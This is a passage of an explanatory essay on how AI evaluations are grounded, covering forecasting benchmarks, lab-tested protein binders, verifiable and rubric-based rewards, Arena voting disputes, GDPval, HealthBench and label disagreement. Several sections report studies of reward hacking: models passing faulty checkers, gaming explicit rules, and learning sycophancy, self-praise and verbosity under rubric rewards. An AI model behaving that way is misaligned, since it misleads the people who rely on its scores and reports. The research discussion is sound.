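The summer result, which Wilson published on December 1, 2026, doesn't show which team is better. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by luck about 94% of the time, but that doesn't establish that they are equal. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could have been somewhat better. The best individual professionals are still ahead. In summer, four of the ten beat every bot, down from nine in spring. But the table shows that the bots have caught up a great deal since mid-2025, and nobody had to judge the quality of their reasoning to find this out.

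Outcome scores can still be misread. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result in July 2026 from its own benchmark. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional forecasting record. Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the market's current price, which is a good forecast. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the benchmark's forecasters had done worse than the price they were given, and that none had clearly beaten it after allowing for the number of comparisons. A program that repeated the price would have ranked near the top. A good score on those questions is therefore weak evidence of skill beyond the market's, even though the outcomes were correct.

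### Physical measurement

Weather forecasters have scored their predictions against outcomes for decades. The US National Hurricane Center predicts where a storm's centre will be at set times up to five days ahead. After the storm, its analysts combine satellite images, aircraft readings and other observations into a "best track", the accepted record of the centre's path. A forecast's error is the distance between the predicted and recorded positions. To compare two models fairly, evaluators average their errors over the same storms and times, because some storms are easier to predict than others. The best track involves some expert judgement, but its uncertainty is usually small compared with the error of a five-day forecast.

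In biology, evaluators often have to run an experiment to get an outcome they can score against. Many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, and AI models can now design new proteins, called binders, to attach to a chosen target. Evaluators can't tell whether a protein will bind by reading its design, so a laboratory has to make it and measure its binding.

Anthropic reported a test of this kind in August 2026. Two of its models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, worked for 24 to 48 hours on each campaign and delivered 30 ranked designs per target, with no human input into the design decisions. Two independent laboratories made every design exactly as delivered. The laboratories got interpretable measurements for 15 of the 16 targets, and the models produced binders for 14 of those.

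Adaptyv, a company that tested the designs, received them without being told which model had made which protein. It measured them by surface plasmon resonance, which detects molecules attaching to a surface by a change in how the surface reflects light. In the simplest model of binding, the fraction of binder molecules with a target attached is

C / (C + K)

where C is the concentration of the target and K, the dissociation constant, is lower for stronger binders. If K is 10 nanomolar, about 9% of the binder molecules are occupied at a concentration of 1 nanomolar, 50% at 10 and 90% at 90. Adaptyv used five concentrations, so it could check whether the signal rose along such a curve. A single odd reading is much less likely to pass for binding.

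OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* followed on November 24, 2026, with laboratory evidence of binding across five targets. The measurements matter because both companies were reporting on their own models and had every reason to want good results, but their wishes can't affect whether a protein binds. Binding is only one step towards a useful drug, though. A strong binder may still be toxic or do nothing for the disease, and a binding test can't detect either problem.

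### Training on verifiable rewards

Mechanical checks matter beyond evaluation because developers also use them to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of output that earned it. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually takes the reward from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards replaces this second model with a checker, such as a test suite. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as suitable subjects. In its account, training maximises

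(average reward from the checker) − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the second term keeps the model from drifting too far from how it behaved before, and β sets how strongly.

A popular method called group relative policy optimization compares a model's attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and the checker passes two. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ 1.7 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.43 ≈ −0.6, so training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the checker's reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of training with human preferences and with automatic checkers, says the main change with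 checkers is that the reward is less noisy but successes may be rare.

Checkable tasks became central because a checker can mark very many attempts with few resources and, unlike a reward model, has no learned preferences for the model being trained to exploit. According to *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), training against such checkers has driven much of the recent progress on tasks with automatically verifiable outcomes. Developers therefore need many checkable tasks. *UI-Mate* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, generates them automatically because writing them by hand is expensive. Each task's checker must return 0 at the starting state and 1 at a reference end state, the same logic as SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests. But a faulty checker can meet both conditions. If the task is to delete the three oldest emails, a checker that only counts emails meets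 them but also rewards deleting the three newest. *UI-Mate* has a second stage to find and repair such checkers.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that this training can fail only if a model finds solutions that pass the check without being correct, but that is a big exception. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that many checks are one-sided, in that failing one is evidence of an error but passing means only that the check found nothing wrong. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out when an imperfect checker makes the reward rise while correctness falls. They also show that what developers observe during training is in general not enough to detect the errors the checker accepts, so developers need extra evidence from audits.

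*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) is more optimistic and argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards. The two positions may be compatible. A checker that errs at random adds noise, which largely averages out over many attempts, whereas one that always accepts the same kind of wrong answer lets the model learn to produce such answers.

### Extending the method to tasks without a checker

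Mechanical checks can't determine whether medical advice is good or an essay is well argued. The main approach in 2026 is to write a rubric, a list of criteria such as "asks how long the pain has lasted", and have a model judge mark each answer against it. The marks add up to a reward. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* describes this as increasingly the default method for open-ended tasks, although every attempt needs a call to a judge, usually an expensive model. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites work in which combining verifiable and rubric rewards worked better than using either alone.

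*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) has a judge compare pairs of the model's own answers and changes the criteria during training, so that the model can't simply adapt to a fixed list. The paper reports a 14.6% improvement over the original model on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, without new data, human labels or a stronger teacher model. But HealthBench also grades answers against rubrics, so the result doesn't show whether the advice improved in ways those rubrics leave out.

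A rubric score can rise a lot while a broader judgement of quality falls. In one medical experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a panel of three leading models compared answers from before and after training. When the judges had the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. The judges had applied the rubric properly, but it rewarded completeness more directly than it penalised padding, irrelevance and factual drift. The experiment doesn't prove that the answers got worse, because the judges without the rubric were also AI models and may have been wrong.

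*QUBRIC* (2026), which writes the questions and rubrics together, provides better evidence. Its training raised scores by an average of 6.3 points on three reasoning benchmarks that weren't used in training, which is harder to explain as mere adaptation to the rubrics. However, *Judging the Judges* (2026) kept the rubric fixed, changed the judge, and got meaningfully different trained models.

People who want scores that a system can't raise through flattery object to rubrics mainly because of the kind of cheating they allow. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that models trained with verifiable rewards tend to game explicit rules, while those trained with rubrics learn sycophancy, self-praise and verbosity. Rubrics may well be the best training signal available for medical advice, but they make scores open to flattery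 again, which mechanical checks were supposed to prevent.

### Coverage, delay and cost

People who build mechanical checks often admit how little the checks cover. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that verifiable rewards usually capture "only a narrow notion of quality" and recommends them as a complement to human feedback. Code that passes every test may still be too clumsy for a project's maintainers to accept. OpenAI says that "automated scoring is tricky to get right" and that an ideal test would ignore unimportant details of a solution but still catch shortcuts.

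Forecasting contests can't score a forecast until the outcome is known, so they favour questions that resolve within months. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that results on short-term questions support only limited conclusions. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest here. The objection is still sound, because a bot that predicts next quarter's car deliveries well may be poor at predicting the next decade.

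Some questions can't be settled by waiting. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of whether voting for a party harms the economy. Even if the party wins and a slump follows, a slump already under way may have caused the win, and nobody can rerun the election to find out. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get around this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes. This lets them score causal forecasts against observed results, but it assumes that the game is enough like the world for the comparison to be useful.

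Measuring outcomes in a laboratory is slow and expensive. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) contrasts biology with mathematics and physics, where researchers can often evaluate ideas without physical experiments. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, used an automated laboratory to speed up their experiments, but each one still cost money.

All of this adds to the pressure to test whatever is easy to score, which the international network warned about. Jimenez and colleagues say coding tasks appealed to them because unit tests make solutions easy to verify. Adaptyv took its 16 protein targets from its own earlier competitions and benchmark, so it already had experience measuring them. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, told Scientific American that designing the best possible experiment is a "hard-hard problem" because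 a solution is hard both to produce and to verify. Her team instead had its model design experiments around a jellyfish protein because its green glow gives a fast, unambiguous signal.

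## The case for human judgement as the standard

Jiao's team could build its experiments around a protein that glows, but someone testing whether a model writes good letters of condolence has no comparable signal to look for. Some evaluators think human judgement is the standard itself for this kind of work, so there is no better measure to replace it.

Suppose a widow reads a letter and finds it cold. An evaluator could count its words or compare it with letters that other widows liked, but no measurement could show that she was wrong. If she changed her mind on a second reading, her second judgement would be the better guide, but the standard would still be her own judgement. In the boiler case, by contrast, the repair showed which readers were wrong.

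The same argument applies in part to advice, prose, design and care. An insulin dose is safe or unsafe regardless of anyone's opinion, but whether an explanation of it helped a frightened patient depends a good deal on the patient. Help can also be treated as an outcome, by checking months later whether the patient is coping. But somebody has to decide that coping is the outcome that counts, and the usual way to find out whether people are coping is to ask them.

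There is also a weaker, practical argument. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chatbot Arena* that tests with fixed answers leave out open-ended use, and that for many complex tasks a definitive ground truth is "sometimes unattainable". But a ground truth may exist even if nobody can reach it, in which case a vote is only an estimate of it. The stronger argument is that for some qualities, people's judgement is itself the ground truth.

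### Whose judgement counts

Users and experts judge different things. A patient may be pleased to hear that his chest pain is indigestion, while the same answer would alarm a cardiologist. A cardiologist may also approve a leaflet that patients can't follow. User satisfaction is the natural standard for whether an answer was clear, kind or useful to the person who asked. Expert judgement suits a legal brief or a discharge summary, because the client or patient often can't tell good work from bad, and "good" means roughly what competent practitioners would accept and be able to use.

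Experts can be poor stand-ins for users. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) measured how consistently raters scored medical consultations. Agreement was high on history taking and warning signs but poor on whether the doctor explained information clearly and addressed the patient's concerns. Those qualities may be vaguer, or the raters may have been guessing at something only the patient could have told them.

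### A precedent from machine translation

Human evaluation of machine translation was slow and expensive, so in 2002 researchers at IBM introduced BLEU, an automatic score. It counts the sequences of one to four words that a translation shares with a human reference translation, and it penalises translations that are too short.

Suppose the reference is "The minister resigned this morning". A system that writes "The minister stepped down this morning" shares four of its six words with the reference, and two of its five pairs of neighbouring words. A system that writes "The minister resigned this evening" shares four of five words and three of four pairs, so it scores higher on overlap, even though it gets the time wrong.

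The automatic translation metric BLEU was useful because it usually ranked systems much as people did. But in a US government evaluation in 2005, the system that human judges ranked first came sixth on BLEU, as Chris Callison-Burch and colleagues pointed out the following year. The field's main annual competition then based its official rankings on human judgement. Automatic scores later improved, largely because developers trained them on human ratings. When BLEU and human judges disagreed, researchers mostly concluded that BLEU was wrong, which suggests that they already regarded human judgement as the standard. Some translation errors are still matters of fact, because a word can be mistranslated even if every judge likes the result.

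### Preference votes

The best-known collection of preference votes for AI models comes from Arena, a public website that opened as Chatbot Arena in 2023. A visitor types any request, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor votes for the better answer, calls a tie, or marks both as bad. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains that after the vote, the site reveals the models' names and picks new models for the next response. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes made while the models are anonymous count towards the rankings.

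Chatbot Arena asks visitors to choose between two answers because they have no common grading scale. One person might give a 7 out of 10 to an answer that another would give a 9, but both can say which of two answers they prefer. By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people.

A raw win rate would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking competitors from paired comparisons. It gives each model i a strength a_i and assumes that

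P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a_i − a_j)))

A program then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Only the differences between strengths affect the predictions, so the leaderboard's operators can fix one model's score at any value. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes a rival leaderboard, fixes the score of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 1,000.

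Leaderboards usually multiply the strengths by 400 / ln 10, or about 174, to give a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. A gap of 100 points is therefore a difference in strength of about 0.576, and the higher-rated model should win with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.576)), or about 64% of the time.

| Gap in points | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
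| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

If model A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 above C, then A should beat C 76% of the time, even if the two have never been compared. This lets a leaderboard rank many models without testing every pair, but it assumes that preferences fit a single order. If voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce their choices. University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports a study in which Bradley-Terry rankings were accurate only when comparisons were spread evenly across the models.

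If the standard is the judgement of the people served, it matters who votes. Scale AI reported that its own voters had a median age of 31, that nearly 89% had a college degree, and that only 7% were 55 or older. Their preferences may be a good guide for a general chatbot but a poor one for a service that helps pensioners with their medication.

The mix of requests matters as well. On Scale AI's leaderboard, versions of Claude that reasoned at length before answering did better on difficult requests, but most requests were not difficult, so these versions had no consistent lead overall. A developer choosing a model for hard technical work could easily be misled by the overall ranking. (Voters also reward length and formatting, which both leaderboards try to adjust for.)

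### The dispute over private testing

A company can gain votes without making its model better for most users. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that Arena's rules helped large companies do this. Companies could enter several unreleased versions of a model under code names, see the scores privately and publish only one. The researchers counted 27 such versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and none from academic laboratories.

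Even if all 27 were equally good, one would score highest by luck, and its score would overstate its quality. Singh and colleagues give their simulated advantage as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. They also entered two identical copies of a model in Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

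Arena replied that the simulation was not based on its votes, and that the researchers had drawn scores from a bell curve whose width they chose and which determined the result. Arena estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrived. It also said that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise, because their margins of error overlapped.

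A rough calculation supports Arena on the size of the effect. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 50 identical variants will on average land about 2.25 standard errors above its true score, which is 14 points, or a win rate of 52% instead of 50%. The advantage is larger when there are fewer votes. The identical copies had margins of roughly ±20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10, and the best of 27 variants with that standard error would gain about 20 points. Both sides seem to be right about the copies. The gap between their scores was noise, and a company would benefit from that noise by publishing the higher score.

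New votes remove that kind of luck, but a company that tests variants that really differ still gains an advantage by choosing the one Arena's voters like best. Arena regards this as a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. That is reasonable if Arena's voters resemble the people who will use the model, but less so if companies start to build models for the voters. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by an AI, with no human votes. The experiment therefore shows that a model can adapt to requests like Arena's, but not how far its Arena score would rise.

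The two sides also disagreed about whether the rules were fair. Singh and colleagues called private testing an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. Arena said that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had published its policy in March 2024. LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, did mention "preview testing" in a post that month. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters models in Arena, and Arena sells evaluations to companies whose models it ranks.

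Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was disappointed that Arena's first replies didn't address cherry-picking. He wanted each top score to come with the number of variants the company had tried and how they had done. He also recalled that the version of Llama 4 at the top of the leaderboard was not the one Meta released. This was the clearest failure, because people had voted for a model that the public couldn't get.

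Arena has since tightened its rules. Its policy, updated in April 2026, requires a company to confirm in writing that the model it tested before release is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows companies to test several variants, but Arena marks a score as preliminary until enough new votes come in after release.

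### Blind comparison by experts

For professional work, an evaluator can replace casual voters with people who do the job. OpenAI built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) this way. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the work a professional produced in response, such as a spreadsheet, legal document or set of slides.

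A model makes three attempts at each of the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public. Three other experts in the occupation grade each attempt, which makes nine comparisons per task. Each expert receives the request, the files and unlabelled pieces of work by the model and the human, then ranks the pieces of work and explains the ranking. A comparison takes more than an hour on average, so it is a very different kind of judgement from a quick vote on a website.

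The experts often disagree. Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict as 1 if the model's work was better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the human's was better, and define the agreement between two experts as 1 minus the difference between their scores. Average agreement was 70.8%. Two experts who chose a winner by tossing coins would get 50%, and two who picked at random among all three verdicts would get about 56%. The researchers argue that chance-corrected measures such as Krippendorff's alpha are harder to apply to ordered scores like these, but this is a weak reason not to use them, because alpha can handle ordered scores.

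One expert's verdict on one piece of work is weak evidence, but an average over 1,980 verdicts is much steadier. If all the verdicts were independent, a win rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 2 points. If the nine verdicts on each task provided no more information than one, the margin would be about 7 points. The actual margin is probably between the two.

Even a precise win rate doesn't show how serious a model's failures are, because a narrow loss and a dangerous mistake count the same. When other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they rated its work as bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time, and as better than the human's about 23% of the time. The experts also combine different qualities in one verdict, so a manager who cares only about correct figures would want a different score. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy,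 and a prompt that told GPT-5 to check its formatting, among other things, raised its win rate by 5 points.

The comparison wasn't perfectly blind either. Claude often wrote in the first person, OpenAI's models used many dashes, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Experts might have guessed whose work they were judging, and a preference for one model or a dislike of AI could then have affected their judgement.

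In the original results, experts judged Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons, the highest figure for any model. By the time Patwardhan and colleagues presented the test at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, the best model had reached about 74%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the results, notes that the public leaderboard reports both wins alone and wins plus ties. The second figure is always at least as high as the first, so two companies' claims are comparable only if both use the same measure.

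Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, runs a variant called GDPval-AA that reports Elo-style scores instead. Version 2.1 lists Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 and Muse Wonder Full second with 1,857. If the scale is the usual Elo one, a 9-point gap means the leader would beat the runner-up about 51% of the time. Converting either score into a win rate against professionals would require a score for the professionals' work on the same scale.

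### Written criteria

A blind comparison shows which piece of work an expert prefers, but the reasons stay mostly in the expert's head. A rubric puts them on paper in advance. For HealthBench, another OpenAI test, 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to write more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion carries points, which are negative for things an answer shouldn't do. A model judge decides separately whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is

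(points earned) / (total of the positive points)

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public version of the test, gives the example of a woman with diabetes who is afraid of needles and about to start insulin. The table applies its criteria to two hypothetical answers. Answer A covers everything but invents some clinical information, and answer B is accurate but incomplete.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
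|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why she needs insulin | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Tells her how to monitor her safety | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Addresses her fear of needles | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Recommends asking her doctor about doses | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| Gives an overly complex explanation | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | **22 available** | **14/22 = 64%** | **11/22 = 50%** |

The answer with the invented information scores higher. A physician who read both might well disagree, but the rubric lets good points offset bad ones, and somebody decided to deduct 8 points for an invention rather than 20. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival test based on medical guidelines, objects that people wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria by hand without a clear reason for ranking one above another. Equal weights wouldn't solve the problem. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) points out that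 several criteria about tone or formatting could then outweigh the one about factual correctness, and that an answer could earn credit several times for the same recommendation if the criteria overlapped.

Writing the criteria down makes these choices visible, so other experts can challenge them. For *PRBench* (2025), a test in law and finance, a second expert reviewed each finished rubric and agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. This isn't evidence that two experts would have written the same rubric, because it is easier to accept a sensible item on someone else's list than to notice what the list lacks.

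A rubric can also make scores depend much less on the grader. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six inexpensive model judges grade answers to 24 questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between the judges only 0.2%. Lin then regraded 12 of the questions with parts of the rubric missing. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. When Lin removed the official answer as well, the scores rose and the judges' reliability fell from 0.888 to 0.628, where 1 means that the judges are interchangeable.

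This is encouraging for examinations, but some writing tasks, such as a letter of condolence, have no official answer. Six of Lin's questions came from sources with no published rubric, and most of these asked for free writing. The judges gave nearly the same mark to every answer on these six questions. Lin had no human graders for comparison, so the marks may have been fair, but they did little to distinguish good writing from adequate writing.

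Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by physicians on 34 of HealthBench's criteria and found that the physicians, usually two per case, split in 22.5% of cases. Differences between individual physicians, such as how strict they were, explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The wording of the criteria may contribute to the disagreement. Three language models sorted the criteria by type, and by majority vote about 70% were normative, meaning that they called for an evaluation and not just a check of facts or procedure. The models agreed with each other only moderately, so the 70% is rough. HealthBench's usual judge, GPT-4.1, agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other, and it also has to judge cases on which they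 split.

The oddest result is that physicians do badly on the test. According to Inspect Evals, physicians who wrote answers without AI scored 13%. Those who could use answers from OpenAI's April 2025 models scored 48%, against 49% for the models alone. The models may be better at answering health questions in writing. But 39% of the criteria concern completeness and only 8% concern the quality of communication, so a busy doctor who typed three correct sentences would miss most of the points. This is awkward if competent practitioners are the standard, because their own answers fail it. The most likely explanation is that the criteria physicians wrote describe an ideal answer that few of them would write.

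OpenAI's later test, HealthBench Professional, partly corrects for this. *MDIA* (2026) describes how OpenAI narrowed 15,079 conversations with clinicians down to 525 cases, and *InclusionMed* (2026) reports a length-adjusted version of the score. *MDIA* still warns against treating such results as clinical validation, partly because a company that sells models has a conflict of interest when it also writes the test.

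Some evaluators combine rubrics with mechanical checks. PhysicianBench, which *InclusionMed* also uses, tests AI agents on 100 tasks in simulated patient records. A program checks whether the agent has changed the record correctly, and a rubric covers its reasoning and documentation. The agent has to pass both, so a well-written note can't make up for a wrong entry in the record.

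## The case that there is no single ground truth

Evaluators who use human judgement as the standard have to decide what to do when people disagree, as HealthBench's physicians did in more than a fifth of cases. Some researchers think an answer key shouldn't reduce people's differing labels to one per item, because there may be no single right label.

Constructivists and perspectivists both conclude that there is no single ground truth, but for different reasons. Constructivists, many of whom work in science and technology studies (the study of how scientists and engineers do their work), hold that people create every ground truth through choices they could have made differently. Perspectivists hold that reasonable people answer many questions differently, so a dataset should keep the full range of labels.

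One can accept either position without the other. A constructivist may be interested in the choices behind a table of crater sizes that nobody disputes, while a perspectivist may consider "Is this comment toxic?" a clear question and still expect different answers to it. But researchers often don't separate the two. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data labelling and concludes both that people manufacture ground truth through a series of choices and that disagreement between raters is a signal rather than noise, though each conclusion needs its own evidence.

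### How people construct a ground truth

*We get the algorithms of our ground truths* (Jaton, 2017) follows three researchers in a European image-processing laboratory who were working on saliency detection, which means finding the parts of a picture that first attract attention. People notice different things, so for years the field had no ground truth for ordinary photographs.

In 2007 Tie Liu and colleagues produced a single ground truth by narrowing the question to "the most salient object" in a picture. From 130,099 images, they picked 20,840 that they judged to contain only one such object. Three workers then drew a rectangle around the object in each image, and the researchers kept about 13,000 images whose rectangles largely coincided. Agreement in the finished dataset was therefore high partly because the researchers had left out the images on which people disagreed.

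The researchers Jaton followed wanted a program that could handle cluttered photographs, include faces, and rank several objects by importance. No existing answer key covered this, so they made their own. They collected 800 photographs, 632 of them with faces, and discussed leaving out well-known basketball players because viewers might mark a face only because they recognised the player. Thirty paid workers drew rectangles around whatever they found salient. The researchers combined the rectangles and spent a week tracing the objects' outlines by hand. When they tested their program on this key, it outperformed all competing published programs.

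A major conference rejected their paper, mainly because they had tested the program only on their own ground truth. One researcher told Jaton that testing on the older datasets made no sense, since most had at most ten pictures of faces and their pictures typically showed a car or a bird in the centre. Jaton adds that the program would have lost to rivals designed for such pictures. A year later the team submitted the same program and data to a smaller conference, presented the ground truth as the main contribution, and won a prize for the best short paper.

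Jaton describes two ways to look at an algorithm. One can take the problem as given and examine how well the algorithm solves it, which he calls the "axiomatic" view, or examine who defined the problem and how, which he calls the "problem-oriented" view. He considers both legitimate, but thinks that two programs built for different ground truths can't be ranked against each other. That claim seems too strong, because one could run both programs on both datasets and learn which is better for cluttered photographs and which is better for photographs of a bird in the middle of the frame.

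Högberg and colleagues argue that even direct measurement involves choices. One survey of Mars counted an impact crater as "fresh" only if an earlier image showed the same place without it. A recent crater would not count if no spacecraft had photographed the spot before the impact, so the label depends partly on where the cameras had pointed.

In another Mars project, researchers trained a model to sort the surface into 14 types of terrain, with 74% accuracy. They then grouped the same pixels into five broader classes, and a new model reached 92%. Högberg and colleagues argue that neither ground truth is "right" until somebody says what it is for. People choosing a landing site for a rover, for example, would have to decide whether five classes are enough. Some of the improvement also comes from the grouping itself, because confusing two kinds of sand no longer counts as an error once they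 belong to the same class. The 18-point gain is therefore weak evidence that the new model is better at recognizing Martian terrain.

Similarly, the mushroom dataset's makers classed specimens of unknown edibility as "poisonous". Högberg and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many papers would have reached different conclusions if the dataset had kept "unknown" as a third class. They also cite a more damaging case, a study of MRI scans in which undocumented processing had made a public dataset artificially easy, and performance fell by 47% on newly collected scans.

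As a remedy, Högberg and colleagues propose "situated reliability", the idea that a ground truth is reliable only in a particular context. "Reliability" here means roughly fitness for a purpose rather than getting the same score twice, and it is not expressed as a number. They want the makers of datasets to state the conditions under which their labels apply, and researchers to build several ground truths for the same problem and compare results on each. As an example to follow, they point to a 2019 study of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which found that sampling the pictures differently could change accuracy greatly even if the rest of the process stayed the same.

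### Perspectivism

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) make the radical claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" and has most to do with agreement. Their evidence comes from asking people what medical sentences express. One sentence reported that patients with kidney failure who had received gadolinium agents showed signs of a fibrosis. Some raters thought it described a cause and others a side effect. The two labels have different definitions, but the sentence fits either. More detailed guidelines could have forced the raters to agree, but only by making them choose labels they might not believe in.

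Aroyo and Welty therefore collected up to about 15 raters' labels for each sentence and kept them all. One sentence got eight votes for "side effect", three for "cause", and one for each of three other options. They score each option by dividing its votes by the length of the whole list of votes, treated as a vector:

side effect: 8 / √(8² + 3² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 8 / √76 ≈ 0.92

cause: 3 / √76 ≈ 0.34

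The highest of these scores is the sentence's clarity, which is 1 if everyone picks the same option. The researchers give sentences with low clarity less weight when they train or test a system, because it seems unfair to penalise the system heavily for an answer people disagree on.

Plank (2022) defends a more moderate position in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*. She distinguishes plausible variation from errors such as slips of attention. She accepts that a single ground truth makes sense for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether a picture contains a bird or what the capital of Italy is. It often doesn't make sense for whether a comment is toxic, or for how to interpret some indirect answers. If someone asks a friend whether everything is OK and the friend replies that she's just mad at her agent, a rater could reasonably record that as a yes or a no.

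Items like these, for which more than one label is reasonable, are indeterminate. *Beyond Consensus*, a January 2026 survey of more than 110 works, traces disagreement to the data, the task and the raters. The remedy depends on the source. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that a task may lack a single right answer because its instructions are vague, or because people who understand it still differ. Better instructions can fix vagueness, but if people differ over values, adding instructions only favors one side's answer.

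Perspectivists also disagree about how long to keep the separate labels. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) defines "weak" perspectivism as collecting many opinions and then reducing them to one label, for example through discussion or a weighted vote. The Dawid-Skene method is weakly perspectivist by this definition. "Strong" perspectivism keeps all the labels through training and testing. Basile and colleagues admit that this costs more, because each item needs several raters, and makes evaluation harder, because there is no single answer to compare an output with.

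### Scoring against a distribution of labels

One solution is to compare the model's probabilities with the shares of raters who chose each label. Suppose six of ten raters call a comment toxic. Model A gives a 95% probability that it is toxic, and model B gives 60%. Both favour the majority's answer, so both get full marks for accuracy. Cross-entropy can separate them:

cross-entropy = −Σ q ln p

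where q is the share of raters who chose a label, p is the probability the model gave it, and the sum runs over the labels. Lower is better. Model A scores −(0.6 ln 0.95 + 0.4 ln 0.05) ≈ 1.23, and model B scores −(0.6 ln 0.60 + 0.4 ln 0.40) ≈ 0.67. Model A does badly because it gave only a 5% probability to a label that four of the ten raters chose.

| Metric | Model A (95%) | Model B (60%) | Better model |
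|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority label | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Cross-entropy against the majority label | 0.05 | 0.51 | A |
| Cross-entropy against all ten labels | 1.23 | 0.67 | B |

Every row has the same two models and ten raters. Which model is better, A or B, depends on whether the evaluator keeps the four dissenting labels.

Under cross-entropy, even a perfect prediction scores above zero when raters disagree. Model B matched the raters exactly and got 0.67. If all ten raters had called the comment toxic, the same 60% prediction would have been poor, but it would have got a better score, 0.51. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, dropped cross-entropy from a contest on predicting disagreement after earlier work had found that it behaved counterintuitively. For most tasks with separate categories, they use the Manhattan distance, which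 adds up the gaps between the predicted and actual shares. It gives model A 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70 and model B zero.

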